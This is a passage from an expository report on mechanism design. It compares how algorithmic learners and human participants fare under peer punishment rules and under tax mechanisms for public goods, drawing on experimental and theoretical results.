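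Another guarantee holds even if average strategies do not converge. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied rings of any size in which each player has two actions and a payoff that depends only on their own action and the previous player's. They also required that a switch by the previous player raise the payoff from one of the player's actions and lower the payoff from the other. In these games, long-run average welfare under a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics is at least that of the worst equilibrium. This is because the games have an equilibrium at which players earn only what they could guarantee themselves against hostile opponents, and a no-regret learner averages at least that much. With five players and M = 3, welfare in the heads-or-tails game is 3.75 at equilibrium and about 8 under learning.

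These results depend on the learning rule. In *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, Ligett and Piliouras note that in the worst case no-regret learners cannot beat even the worst equilibrium, but natural learning rules sometimes beat the best one. They also describe a market where sellers who compete on price earn no profit at equilibrium but can earn substantial profits while using no-regret learning. Those profits come from buyers, so they don't increase social welfare if the buyers count as agents.

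### Learners that do worse

Fast learning can also reduce welfare when the only equilibrium is optimal. Piliouras and colleagues analysed a large population of drivers who choose between two identical roads. If a share x of the drivers takes a road, the delay there is proportional to x^p. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimises total delay. The drivers learn using multiplicative weights, with a parameter a that measures how strongly they react to the delays they see.

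If a is below 2^(p+1)/p, traffic that starts near the even split settles there. Above that threshold, drivers overreact. Most take one road, find it congested, move together to the other, and keep switching back and forth. As a grows, average delay approaches 2^p times the optimum.

For p = 1, the threshold is 4. Solving for the two-round cycle gives an average delay of 1.5 times the optimum at a = 5 and 1.97 times at a = 10, close to the limit of 2. For p = 4, the threshold is 8. Just above it, about 97% of drivers take the same road in any given round, which makes the average delay about 14 times the optimum. On roads with different capacities, under another standard learning rule, Piliouras and colleagues found chaotic traffic, which fluctuates without ever repeating a pattern.

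The welfare floor does not apply to these drivers because their regret keeps growing. When the swings are large, a driver who stayed on one road would meet heavy traffic only every other day, while a driver who follows the crowd meets it every day. Smaller steps would restore the guarantee by lowering a, which is roughly the drivers' learning rate times N^p, where N is the number of drivers. But a also rises with N, and with p = 4, doubling the number of drivers multiplies it by 16. Drivers settle fastest when their learning rate puts a at exactly half the threshold, but they could find that rate only if they knew both N and p.

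A mechanism can move learners past the threshold at which traffic stops settling. Suppose that p = 1 and a = 3, so traffic settles, and then add the textbook congestion toll, which charges drivers for the delay they impose on others. Here the toll equals the delay itself, so it doubles the cost drivers react to and raises a to 6. The toll doesn't change the equilibrium, because traffic already splits evenly there, but it starts the swings among these learners and raises their average delay by about 74%.

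### Steering learners towards high welfare

Over time, the joint play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over combinations of actions such that no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action. A game can have many of these equilibria, with very different welfare, so a designer might hope to guide the learners to the best one.

In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) proved that two players with n actions each need roughly n rounds, in the hardest games, to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with close to the highest welfare. The result assumes that P ≠ NP and that the players are limited to polynomial-time computation. The proof treats T rounds of play as a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. When T is 1, the task is to find the best Nash equilibrium, which is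 NP-hard. When T is n, the mixture can represent any joint distribution, and linear programming finds the best equilibrium in polynomial time. The proof shows that the problem stays hard until T is close to n.

The barrier remains even if the players know the whole game and coordinate fully, so a mediator with the same computing power could not remove it. How much it matters depends on n, the number of available actions. Choosing among ten prices would use up about ten rounds, but if each action is a complete bidding plan, n may be in the millions.

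Anagnostides and Sandholm proved that a learning rule called clairvoyant gradient descent guarantees more welfare than smoothness alone does, while still leading to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This stronger guarantee is specific to that rule, and agents who use a different one have only the general guarantee from smoothness.

A cruder rule, under which every agent in the public goods game picks the action that adds most to the group's total, is more fragile. Everyone contributes from the first round, so there is no transient loss. But if one agent switches to an ordinary payoff-seeking rule, it soon free-rides and out-earns the others, which gives them a reason to switch too. A developer who controls every agent can prevent this, but the operator of an open market usually can't.

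### When new agents keep arriving

In many markets the learning phase never ends, because new agents keep replacing experienced ones. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) models this by having each player leave with probability p after every round, so players stay for 1/p rounds on average. A newcomer with arbitrary preferences replaces each player who leaves.

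The earlier derivation fails when players come and go because it compares each agent with one fixed part in the optimum. Replacing a single bidder in an auction may change what every bidder receives in the best allocation. Lykouris and colleagues instead used an allocation that is nearly as good as the optimum but changes little when players are replaced. They also required agents to have low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every long stretch of rounds, so that agents cannot rely on what worked in the distant past. The game in each round must still satisfy a version of smoothness.

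Under these conditions, the best possible welfare was at most about 4 times actual welfare in auctions where each bidder wants one item, and about twice actual welfare in large markets. In large traffic networks with linear delays, total delay was at most about 2.5 times the minimum. The method of Lykouris and colleagues lets nearly a constant share of the players change in every round. If agents instead restarted their learning after every announced change, p would have to be around ε²/n to keep the extra loss to a fraction ε of the optimum. With 10,000 players and ε = 0.1, that allows only one replacement every 100 rounds.

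Continual change in the benchmark still lowers the floor. In the ten-agent example, if each agent's part in the benchmark changes every 1,000 rounds, a typical adaptive-regret bound gives a floor of about 1.96 after 10,000 rounds, instead of 2.42. If each part changes every 100 rounds, the floor is about 0.80, and playing for longer does not raise it.

Turnover can also reverse the long-run ranking of schemes A and B. If 1% of players are replaced each round and every newcomer needs 16 sanctions to learn, like the illustrative player described earlier, about 15% of players are free-riding at any time. Scheme A then yields about 109 tokens a round and scheme B about 113, however long the game lasts. A is better only if turnover is below about 0.66% a round, meaning that players stay for more than roughly 150 rounds on average.

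### The case for equilibrium analysis

Unlike these results, equilibrium analysis needs no model of the learner, only the rules, the actions and the payoffs. The optimistic result for the heads-or-tails game depends on replicator dynamics and unequal starting points, and the pessimistic one for traffic depends on how strongly drivers react. A designer who gets these details wrong may get a worse forecast than equilibrium analysis would have given.

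An equilibrium also always exists in games with finitely many players and actions if players may randomise. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) recounts that this guarantee allowed economists to reason about new markets and institutions before anyone had used them. Equilibria remain relevant during learning because if the strategies of no-regret learners converge, they must converge to an equilibrium.

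Learning agents may not settle at an equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites a long line of theoretical and empirical work that finds cycles. A good equilibrium can also be computationally intractable to find, even with only two players, and agents may have no way to coordinate on one equilibrium among several. Equilibrium welfare is therefore a weaker forecast of what agents will earn. It is still a useful test of whether a mechanism gives agents a reason to abandon good behaviour once they have reached it, and a designer can run that test without knowing what learning software the agents will use.

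## Experiments in which people punish each other

Experiments with peer punishment have measured how long people take to settle under a new rule and how much they lose in the meantime, which a designer can't learn from theory alone. But researchers disagreed for years about whether punishment leaves groups better off, partly because their games differed in length.

### Ten rounds

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each deduction point took a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, and additional points became more expensive for the punisher. Forty students stayed in the same group throughout. The other 72 changed groups at random after every round, so they could expect to gain almost nothing from punishing anyone.

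Punishment raised average contributions from 7.5 tokens to 17.0 in the fixed groups and from 3.7 to 11.5 in the changing ones. In the first round, however, players earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups were earning more with punishment by round 4, but the changing groups took about nine rounds to reach that point. By round 10, players earned roughly 20% more with punishment in the fixed groups and 10% more in the changing ones.

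Even then, punishment used up much of the gain from cooperation. The fixed groups' contributions in the last round would have put them about 41% ahead if nobody had punished anyone, so they kept about half of the possible gain. The changing groups kept about a third.

Contributions jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so these players did not have to discover the sanction by trial and error. But experience still mattered. When players in fixed groups contributed less than the maximum and were punished, they contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases. Fehr and Gächter concluded that groups had to actually punish before the threat became fully credible.

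Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes two other short experiments, neither longer than ten rounds, in which punishment sustained cooperation but left the players poorer.

### Fifty rounds

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) suspected that 10 rounds were too few. They recruited 207 people to play in fixed groups of three and told them whether the game would last 10 rounds or 50. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token paid half a token to every group member. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

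According to Yong, punishment raised contributions in the ten-round games by about 3.6 tokens per person per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. Under the payoff rule, an extra token contributed by everyone adds half a token to each person's earnings, so punishment itself must have cost about 6.5 tokens per person per round in the short games and 1.8 in the long ones.

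People who knew they would play 50 rounds contributed more and punished less in the first ten than people in the short games, and they earned more from the start. The early loss in the long games was therefore smaller, as well as spread over more rounds. The break-even formula treats this loss as fixed, but here it depended on the announced length of the game. A designer who runs a ten-round trial of a mechanism meant to last for years may overestimate its early loss.

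Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter explaining that in the long run "punishment just works as a threat". The groups first had to carry out that threat, as Fehr and Gächter's groups had.

### When the target can hit back

Anonymity protected the punishers in these experiments. Players had one chance to punish in each round and could not tell who had punished them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, tested what happens without that protection. They had 120 students at the University of Melbourne play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three treatments:

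- **No punishment.** Players only chose their contributions.
- **Anonymous punishment.** Each round had one punishment stage, and players' identification numbers changed every round, so nobody could pursue a grudge.
- **Open punishment.** Players kept their numbers, saw who had punished whom, and could continue punishing in further stages until everyone stopped or ran out of tokens.

Punishment had the same costs as in the game of Gächter and colleagues. Contributions averaged 5.17 tokens without punishment, 13.54 with anonymous punishment and 12.63 with open punishment. The chance to retaliate therefore made little difference to contributions.

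In rounds 1–15, players earned an average of 23.53 tokens a round without punishment, 23.55 with anonymous punishment and 23.45 with open punishment. In rounds 16–30, they earned 22.67, 27.69 and 24.34. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also estimated, in five-round blocks, how much earnings differed from those of groups that could not punish. Adding up these estimates gives the running totals below, in tokens per person.

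| Rounds | Anonymous, per round | Anonymous, total so far | Open, per round | Open, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −2.9 | −14 | −3.0 | −15 |
| 6–10 | +0.7 | −11 | +1.4 | −8 |
| 11–15 | +2.2 | 0 | +1.4 | −1 |
| 16–20 | +3.7 | +19 | +2.1 | +9 |
| 21–25 | +5.4 | +46 | −0.2 | +8 |
| 26–30 | +5.9 | +76 | +3.2 | +24 |

Anonymous punishment broke even after about 15 rounds. If the experiment had stopped after ten, each player would have been 11 tokens behind, and punishment would have looked like a failure. Each per-round estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 tokens, so the true break-even point could be several rounds earlier or later.

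Groups with open punishment also made up their early losses, but over the whole game they led by an average of only 0.8 tokens a round, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The working paper prints an overall average of 23.00 tokens for this treatment, but the figures for the two halves of the game average 23.90, which also fits the contribution and punishment figures.) With open punishment, players assigned 1.05 points per round in the first half and 0.80 in the second, a smaller drop than with anonymous punishment, where the figure fell from 0.96 to 0.29.

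Feuds within two groups accounted for most of the persistent punishment. In one group, all four players were contributing everything by round 18. In round 19 one of them contributed only 9 tokens, which cost the group 6.6 tokens. Another player responded with 27 deduction points, spending almost a whole round's earnings and destroying 108 tokens in all. The target contributed fully in the next round but retaliated with 10 points, and the feud lasted until round 24. Everyone was contributing 20 tokens again while it continued, so a designer who tracked only contributions would have missed it.

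Feuds can wipe out the gain from cooperation, but ten groups are too few to show how often they will. The difference in earnings between anonymous and open punishment was not statistically significant, even in the second half. The scores also include only tokens. As Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out, people who pay to punish presumably value doing so, and being punished may be worse than losing the tokens alone.

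Punishers do not always target free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues found that in some of their 16 cities, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. In some places this was enough to cancel the effect of punishment on cooperation.

### When the record is wrong

Outside the laboratory, people often misjudge who has contributed. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner built such mistakes into a fifty-round game modelled on that of Gächter and colleagues. Players in groups of three each contributed either all 20 of their tokens or none. In half the treatments, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing on the public record as a free-rider, and everyone knew this.

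Regular punishment took three tokens from the target for each token spent, up to the target's earnings in that round. Strong punishment took six, with no such cap. The table shows averages per person per round.

| Record and punishment | Contribution | Points assigned | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, none | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate, regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Accurate, strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
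| Errors, none | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| Errors, regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| Errors, strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

When the record contained errors, earnings fell and then rose as punishment became more severe. Regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left players with 19.10 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Earnings in rounds 31–50 were much the same as in rounds 11–30, so welfare was lower in the long run, not just temporarily.

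The evidence is weaker for the left side of the U than for the right. The fall from 22.02 to 19.10 tokens was significant in a regression that controlled for trends over time, but not in a simple comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). The difference between regular and strong punishment was significant in the simple comparison.

The earlier argument for using the mildest sanction that deters assumed that the designer knows which one that is. Here the players decided how much to punish, and with regular punishment they never deterred free-riding reliably. A strong deduction point destroyed seven tokens instead of four, but players used fewer than half as many points. When there were errors, punishment therefore cost each player about 4.5 tokens a round when it was strong and 5.7 when it was regular. Even so, strong punishment only raised earnings to roughly what they would have been without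 punishment.

Part of the problem was that contributors who were punished became less likely to contribute in the next round. This drop was smaller when their record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them. It was also smaller under strong punishment.

The treatments with accurate records are also relevant to the earlier dispute, because they show that punishment does not always bring a large benefit over fifty rounds. Regular punishment raised earnings in these treatments by only 0.86 tokens a round, which was not statistically significant. Gächter and colleagues found a gain of about 3 in a game with the same length, group size and punishment rate. The all-or-nothing contributions may explain the difference.

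### When early losses compound

In all of these games, players received a fresh 20 tokens every round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2019), in *The Dose Does it*, let losses carry over. Each player started with 20 tokens, and in later rounds could contribute whatever they had left from the round before, plus two more tokens. The game lasted 20 rounds. Players could punish each other in nine of the 18 groups of four.

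Early punishment reduces the group's final wealth far more under this rule. A group that contributes half of its wealth each round grows by 30% a round, leaving aside the supplement. At that rate, a token destroyed in round 1 leaves the group about 146 tokens poorer at the end of round 20. The transient loss now keeps growing after people stop punishing, because the group also loses the growth on every token it destroyed.

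Groups that could punish finished no richer than groups that couldn't (p = 0.73). Without punishment, the groups that contributed more in the first round finished richer. With punishment, first-round contributions did not predict final wealth. Early retaliation did, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.063). Retaliation was more common in groups where all the high contributors had punished in the first round. One group that could punish contributed a larger share of its wealth than the average group without punishment for most of the game, yet stayed about as poor as the second-poorest group without punishment.

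Avoiding punishment did not ensure success either. One group hardly punished until round 19 and finished level with the median group among those that could not punish. Rockenbach and Wolff argue that successful groups need a shared understanding of when punishment is acceptable.

With nine groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The players' incentives were also unusual, because the payment formula kept the experiment affordable by raising a player's payment only 22% when their final wealth doubled. Punishment may also have had less room than usual to increase cooperation, which can grow without it when income carries over. *Growth and Inequality in Public Good Games* (2014) reports that contributions in a similar game rose over time even when nobody could punish.

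### Messages, disapproval and rewards

A designer might avoid the early losses by asking people to cooperate. At the University of Auckland, groups of four played ten ordinary rounds. Some groups could then punish, while others heard a message asking everyone to contribute everything. The message raised earnings almost at once, while punishment took time to work. The groups that heard the message earned more in at least eight of the next ten rounds.

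When the game continued for 20 rounds after the change, the effect of the message wore off and punishment overtook it in the later rounds. The experimenter also read the message less often in this longer version, which may have weakened its effect. Punishment did not overtake a variant in which the experimenter repeated the message and surprised the players with a fresh start after 12 rounds. However, no punishment group had a fresh start, which may explain part of that variant's advantage.

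The effect of costless criticism also fades. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students play 40 rounds in fixed groups of four without telling them how long the game would be. Some groups could punish, others could only send disapproval points that had no effect on earnings, and a control group could do neither. Contributions kept growing in the groups that could punish. Disapproval raised contributions at first, but by the last seven rounds they were no higher than in the control group.

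Punishment was slow to raise earnings here as well. In the first seven rounds, groups with punishment earned about 14 tokens a round less than the control groups. In the last seven they earned about 6 more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their contributions in those last rounds were about 31 tokens higher, which should have been worth nearly 19 tokens to the group, so roughly 13 tokens a round were still being lost to punishment. A rough extrapolation, assuming the gap in earnings closed at a steady pace, suggests that punishment would have needed about 53 rounds to break even, more than three times the 15 needed in Melbourne. Contributions in the control groups also recovered unexpectedly about halfway through, which made punishment harder to justify.

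The anonymous rewards described earlier often had weak or short-lived effects. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* suggests that anonymity was part of the reason, because players who cannot be identified have less to gain from being generous. Rewards have led to better results in repeated games where players can recognise one another.

### Changing everything at once

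These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results disagree. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, 2025) varied 14 features of the game together, including group size, the number of rounds (from 1 to 30) and whether players could chat. They ran games in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The study covered 360 conditions and 7,100 people, who took part online.

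Each group's score measures its earnings over the whole game, including early losses, on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything). In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, run to test predictions from the first, the average score was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

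The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, which measured each setting more precisely, it ranged from a 44% reduction in the score to a 29% increase. Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of where punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate, and the gain was smaller if they could see one another's earnings. Punishment was also more effective where players could reward each other.

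That finding is hard to reconcile with the long games of Gächter and colleagues and of Engelmann and Nikiforakis, where punishment eventually left groups better off without chat. Differences in baseline contributions may explain some of the conflict. Groups without punishment contributed 73% of their tokens in the online games but only 26% in Melbourne, so punishment had much more room to raise contributions in Melbourne.

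Alsobay and colleagues also found that the cost and severity of punishment hardly helped to predict its effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ambrus and Greiner's results on severity, since their strong punishment was harsher than any in the online games. Their clearest U-shape also appeared when the record contained errors, which the online games did not vary.

People predicted these outcomes poorly. A statistical model fitted to the first wave accounted for 53% of the variation in earnings under punishment in the second. The pooled forecasts of 53 academics accounted for 2%, about the same as guessing the average every time, and none of the 553 people who made forecasts beat the model. The model had the advantage of being fitted to hundreds of trials in varied settings, an approach a designer could copy.

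### Fixed groups and last rounds

Most of the long experiments kept the same people together throughout, so each group learned only once. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups whose members changed every round took more than twice as long to benefit from punishment as fixed groups did, and by the end their gain from it was half as large. Even in the changing groups, all the players were gaining experience at the same time, so a steady arrival of newcomers would probably lengthen the break-even horizon further.

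Most players also knew when the game would end. In the fifty-round games of Gächter and colleagues, average earnings dropped sharply in the last round, when free-riders no longer had to fear later punishment, nor punishers later retaliation. One round is 2% of a fifty-round average but 10% of a ten-round average, so end effects can make punishment look worse in short experiments. End effects cannot explain the whole early loss, because Fehr and Gächter's groups did worst in the first round and were ahead by the last.

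Sparks and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling participants when the experiment would end. An institution with no closing date also avoids it, but only for members who expect to stay. Members who are about to leave know which round is their last, and may treat the others differently because of it.

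## Experiments with tax mechanisms for public goods

In the peer-punishment experiments, players decided whom to punish and how severely. Tax mechanisms remove that discretion. Each player sends a message, such as a request for some quantity of a public good, and a fixed formula turns everyone's messages into a quantity to produce and a tax for each player. Economists have found several formulas with fully efficient equilibria, so these formulas often tie when ranked by equilibrium welfare. Experiments can still distinguish them by measuring what groups earn while players are learning.

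Van Essen and colleagues ran the most direct test, with three formulas in the same small economy. A unit of the good costs 12 experimental dollars to produce. From x units, the three players receive values of 22x − x², 16x − x² and 28x − x². The group's surplus, meaning total value minus production cost, is therefore

54x − 3x²,

which peaks at 243 when x is 9.

All three formulas lead to the same equilibrium outcome, called a Lindahl outcome. Each player pays a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to that player. At 9 units these prices are 4, −2 and 10. The second player would prefer a smaller quantity and receives 2 per unit as compensation. The prices add up to 12, so the taxes exactly cover the cost, and each player ends up 81 better off than without the good.

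### Requests, prices and predictions

Mark Walker, one of the experimenters, had proposed the first formula in 1981. Each player requests a number of units, which may be negative, and x is the sum of the requests r1, r2 and r3. The taxes are

player 1: (4 + r3 − r2) × x

player 2: (4 + r1 − r3) × x

player 3: (4 + r2 − r1) × x.

The prices in brackets always add up to 12, so the budget balances whatever the players do. A player's own request changes the quantity but not that player's price, so each player wants the quantity at which the last unit is worth exactly that price to them. All three want the same quantity only at the Lindahl outcome.

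The difficulty is reaching the equilibrium. If each player responds as well as possible to the others' requests from the previous round, the gap between the group's quantity and the equilibrium quantity doubles and changes sign each round. If the equilibrium is 9 units, a group that produces 10 will next produce 7, then 13, and so on until the requests reach the limits that the experimenters set.

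The other two formulas require a second number from each player, a prediction of x. Healy and Mathevet prove in *Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments* that a mechanism with only one number per player cannot both fully implement Lindahl outcomes and be contractive. Contractiveness is a strong form of stability in which best responses bring any two sets of messages closer together.

Kim published a two-number formula in 1993, and Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, generalised it. Call the gap between a player's prediction and the actual quantity that player's error. In the three-player economy, each player's tax is

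[4 − g × (others' requests) + (g/3) × (others' predictions)] × x

+ ½ × (own error)² + (d/2) × (sum of others' squared errors).

Kim's formula sets g = 1 and d = 0, so players pay a penalty only for their own prediction errors. Van Essen and colleagues ran Chen's formula with g = 21 and d = 8, so players also pay for everyone else's errors, at eight times the rate for their own. At equilibrium every prediction is correct, so the penalties are zero.

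Before then, the penalty terms can be very large. If every prediction is off by 5, they cost each player 12.5 under Kim's formula and 12.5 + 4 × (25 + 25) = 212.5 under Chen's. A player gains 81 at equilibrium, and under Chen's formula the penalties exceed that gain when every prediction is off by slightly more than 3.

Wrong predictions also distort the prices, often with a larger effect. Adding up the three taxes and subtracting the cost of production leaves a budget surplus of

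2g × (average error) × x + (½ + d) × (sum of squared errors).

When x is 9, Chen's formula collects 403.5 more than the good costs if all three predictions are one unit too high, and 352.5 less if they are all one unit too low. Kim's formula collects 19.5 too much and 16.5 too little in the same cases. One-unit errors under Chen's formula can therefore move more money into or out of the group than the total value the good can ever create.

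### Why the penalties pull players towards equilibrium

Chen's large weights make the game supermodular, which roughly means that a player gains more from raising their own numbers when the others raise theirs.

Suppose another player requests one more unit. Under Chen's formula, your price falls by 21, which makes a higher request more attractive. But the extra unit also lowers the value of any further unit to you by 2, and adds 17 to the penalty for pushing the quantity further above the predictions. Your gain from requesting more therefore rises by 2. If another player instead raises their prediction by one unit, your price rises by 7. But you also pay for that player's error, which you can reduce only by moving the quantity towards their prediction. This adds 8 to your gain from requesting more, so the gain rises by 1 overall. Under Kim's formula, the higher request reduces your gain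 from requesting more by 2, and the higher prediction reduces it by 1/3.

This property leads to convergence because when one player raises their message, the others have more reason to raise theirs. If all players start from their lowest messages and keep responding to the last round, their messages can only rise, and they stop at an equilibrium. The same happens in reverse if they start from their highest messages. Any other starting point produces a path between these two, so if the game has only one equilibrium, every path ends there. Chen cites a proof by Milgrom and Roberts that this holds for a wide class of learning rules, which matters because people do not all learn in the same way.

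Supermodularity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Kim's formula lacks it, yet when players in this economy best respond to the previous round's messages, errors in the quantity still shrink by about 18% a round on average. Supermodularity is also not enough to predict which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several. Chen warned that the budget might not balance away from equilibrium, and said that how serious this would be depended on how quickly real groups converged.

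### Forty rounds with each formula

Van Essen and colleagues recruited undergraduates at the University of Arizona, and nine groups of three played under each formula for 40 rounds. Players knew only their own valuation. They had a calculator that showed what any combination of messages would earn them, and most used it in almost every round. The table shows averages for each block of ten rounds. The imbalance is the absolute difference between taxes and production cost, and the last column gives the share of players who did worse than they would have without the good.

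| Formula | Rounds | Distance of requests from equilibrium | Surplus from the good | Budget imbalance | Players worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1–10 | 2.6 | 69 | 2,038 | 44% |
| | 11–20 | 1.5 | 204 | 875 | 31% |
| | 21–30 | 1.6 | 190 | 994 | 37% |
| | 31–40 | 1.5 | 189 | 947 | 43% |
| Kim | 1–10 | 3.3 | 134 | 92 | 20% |
| | 11–20 | 3.1 | 150 | 72 | 15% |
| | 21–30 | 2.8 | 188 | 54 | 4% |
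| | 31–40 | 2.4 | 186 | 43 | 6% |
| Walker | 1–10 | 3.9 | 137 | 0 | 23% |
| | 11–20 | 5.4 | 56 | 0 | 37% |
| | 21–30 | 4.8 | 25 | 0 | 29% |
| | 31–40 | 4.4 | 100 | 0 | 28% |

Chen's formula brought requests closest to equilibrium, as the theory predicts. After the first ten rounds, the difference in distance between any two formulas was statistically significant. But requests stopped getting closer well before the end, and taxes never settled at the Lindahl levels under any formula. In the last ten rounds, the average player's tax differed from its Lindahl level by 378 under Chen's formula, 86 under Walker's and 30 under Kim's.

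The surplus from the good did not differ significantly between formulas in the first ten rounds. After that, Walker's formula produced significantly less than the other two. Chen's produced significantly more than Kim's only in rounds 11–20 (p = 0.012), and by the end the two were almost equal. So having requests closer to equilibrium did not make a lasting difference to the quantity of the good or its value.

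Budget imbalances were significantly larger under Chen's formula than under Kim's in all four blocks. A few extreme rounds, one with an imbalance of 16,248, inflate Chen's averages, but even the median over the last 30 rounds was 465, nearly twice the maximum surplus, compared with 38 under Kim's formula. From round 21 on, Kim's formula also left significantly fewer players worse off than either alternative.

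### Whether an unspent tax is a loss

The ranking of the formulas depends on how these imbalances are counted. Van Essen and colleagues count both tax surpluses and deficits as costs, because excess taxes take money from the players and outsiders have to cover any shortfall. If the treasury is counted as one of the agents, the imbalances are transfers, and only the surplus from the good affects total welfare. Multiplying the averages above by ten rounds gives these totals per group.

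| After round | Chen, imbalance ignored | Kim, imbalance ignored | Chen, imbalance as a cost | Kim, imbalance as a cost | Walker, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 690 | 1,340 | −19,690 | 420 | 1,370 |
| 20 | 2,730 | 2,840 | −26,400 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| 30 | 4,630 | 4,720 | −34,440 | 2,540 | 2,180 |
| 40 | 6,520 | 6,580 | −42,020 | 3,970 | 3,180 |

When imbalances count as a cost, Kim's formula doesn't overtake Walker's until about round 27. A designer who expected conditions to change every 20 rounds would therefore have preferred Walker's, even though it never converges. When imbalances are ignored, Kim's formula moves ahead in round 11. Chen's then finishes only 60 behind Kim's, having lost more than that in its first ten rounds.

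Neither treatment seems right for every setting. A national treasury that collects too much can spend the excess elsewhere, so most of the excess is a transfer. A club with no outside backer can't run a deficit of 900 to provide a good worth at most 243. A fund that carries money from surplus rounds to deficit rounds would avoid some of the cost, though it would need large reserves. Even a perfect fund would not help individual players with ruinous tax bills. More than 40% of players were worse off under Chen's formula in the last ten rounds, and outside a laboratory many of them would presumably try to leave.

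Van Essen and colleagues also tested whether smaller weights would solve the problem, running nine more groups with g = 9 and d = 3, the smallest values that keep this economy supermodular. Under the budget formula, a one-unit overestimate by everyone creates a budget surplus of 172.5 with these weights, instead of 403.5. Yet imbalances were generally only 10% to 30% smaller, and 68% of them still exceeded the maximum surplus. The weaker incentives left groups further from equilibrium, which probably explains why imbalances fell by less than the formula suggests. In the last ten rounds the good generated a surplus of 132, compared with 189 under the larger weights (p = 0.040).

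### Predicting which mechanisms will settle

A designer would like to know whether a formula converges before trying it on people. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, looked for a simple model of behaviour that would answer this for many formulas at once. Groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology played 50 rounds under one of five mechanisms, with four groups for each:

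- **Voluntary contribution.** Players pay for whatever they add.
- **Proportional tax.** Players request quantities and split the cost equally.
- **Groves–Ledyard.** Players split the cost equally, but also pay a penalty for requests that differ from the average of the others' requests.
- **Walker.** The formula described above, extended to five players.
- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG).** Players state how much they value the good, and an algorithm chooses the quantity that would be best if the statements were true. Each player pays an equal share of the cost plus the net benefit that their statement takes away from the others.

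In Healy's model, players assume that the others will send the average of their recent messages, and choose their best response. Averaging over five rounds fitted the data best. For the first four mechanisms, the model was more accurate overall than assuming that players were already at equilibrium. It also identified the efficient mechanisms under which behaviour would settle. Behaviour converged close to equilibrium under Groves–Ledyard but not under Walker's formula. With five players under Walker's formula, responding only to the last round would multiply errors in the quantity of the public good by four.

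VCG should be easier for learners, because telling the truth is a best response whatever the others do. Yet only 54% of statements were fully truthful, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds, and no group had all five players tell the truth in the same round. Once the others' statements are fixed, many false statements lead to the same quantity and the same payoff as the true one, so players have no reason to switch to the truth. Most untruthful statements were close to these equally good responses, and they did little harm to the group because they left the quantity almost unchanged.

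VCG was the most efficient of the five mechanisms, followed by Groves–Ledyard. Healy measured efficiency as a share of the highest possible total, including the money players started with, so a group that produced nothing would score 71%. Walker's formula guarantees that every player gains from taking part at equilibrium, but in the experiment the group was often no better off than without the mechanism. Its average efficiency was not significantly above 71% in 38 of the 50 rounds, and was significantly below it in four.

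VCG also collects more than the good costs, and Healy treated the excess as waste. With the valuations in this experiment, that waste was less than 1% at equilibrium. Healy acknowledges that other valuations would make it larger and could reverse the ranking. Chen and Tang had earlier compared the other two efficient mechanisms. By Healy's account, they also found Groves–Ledyard significantly more efficient than Walker's formula, apparently because of the same instability.

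### How strong the penalty should be

The Groves–Ledyard formula has a punishment parameter, written here as k. With n players, each pays an equal share of the production cost plus

(k/2) × [(n − 1)/n × (own request − average of others' requests)² − variance of others' requests].

The first term penalises players whose requests differ from the others'. The second is a rebate that depends only on the others' requests, so players cannot increase it by changing their own. Penalties and rebates cancel across the group in every round. Suppose four players request one unit each and a fifth requests two. With k = 100, the fifth player pays a penalty of 40 and each of the others receives 10. With k = 1, the amounts are 0.4 and 0.1. Unlike the penalties in Chen's formula, these are transfers within the group, so raising k does not directly cost the group anything.

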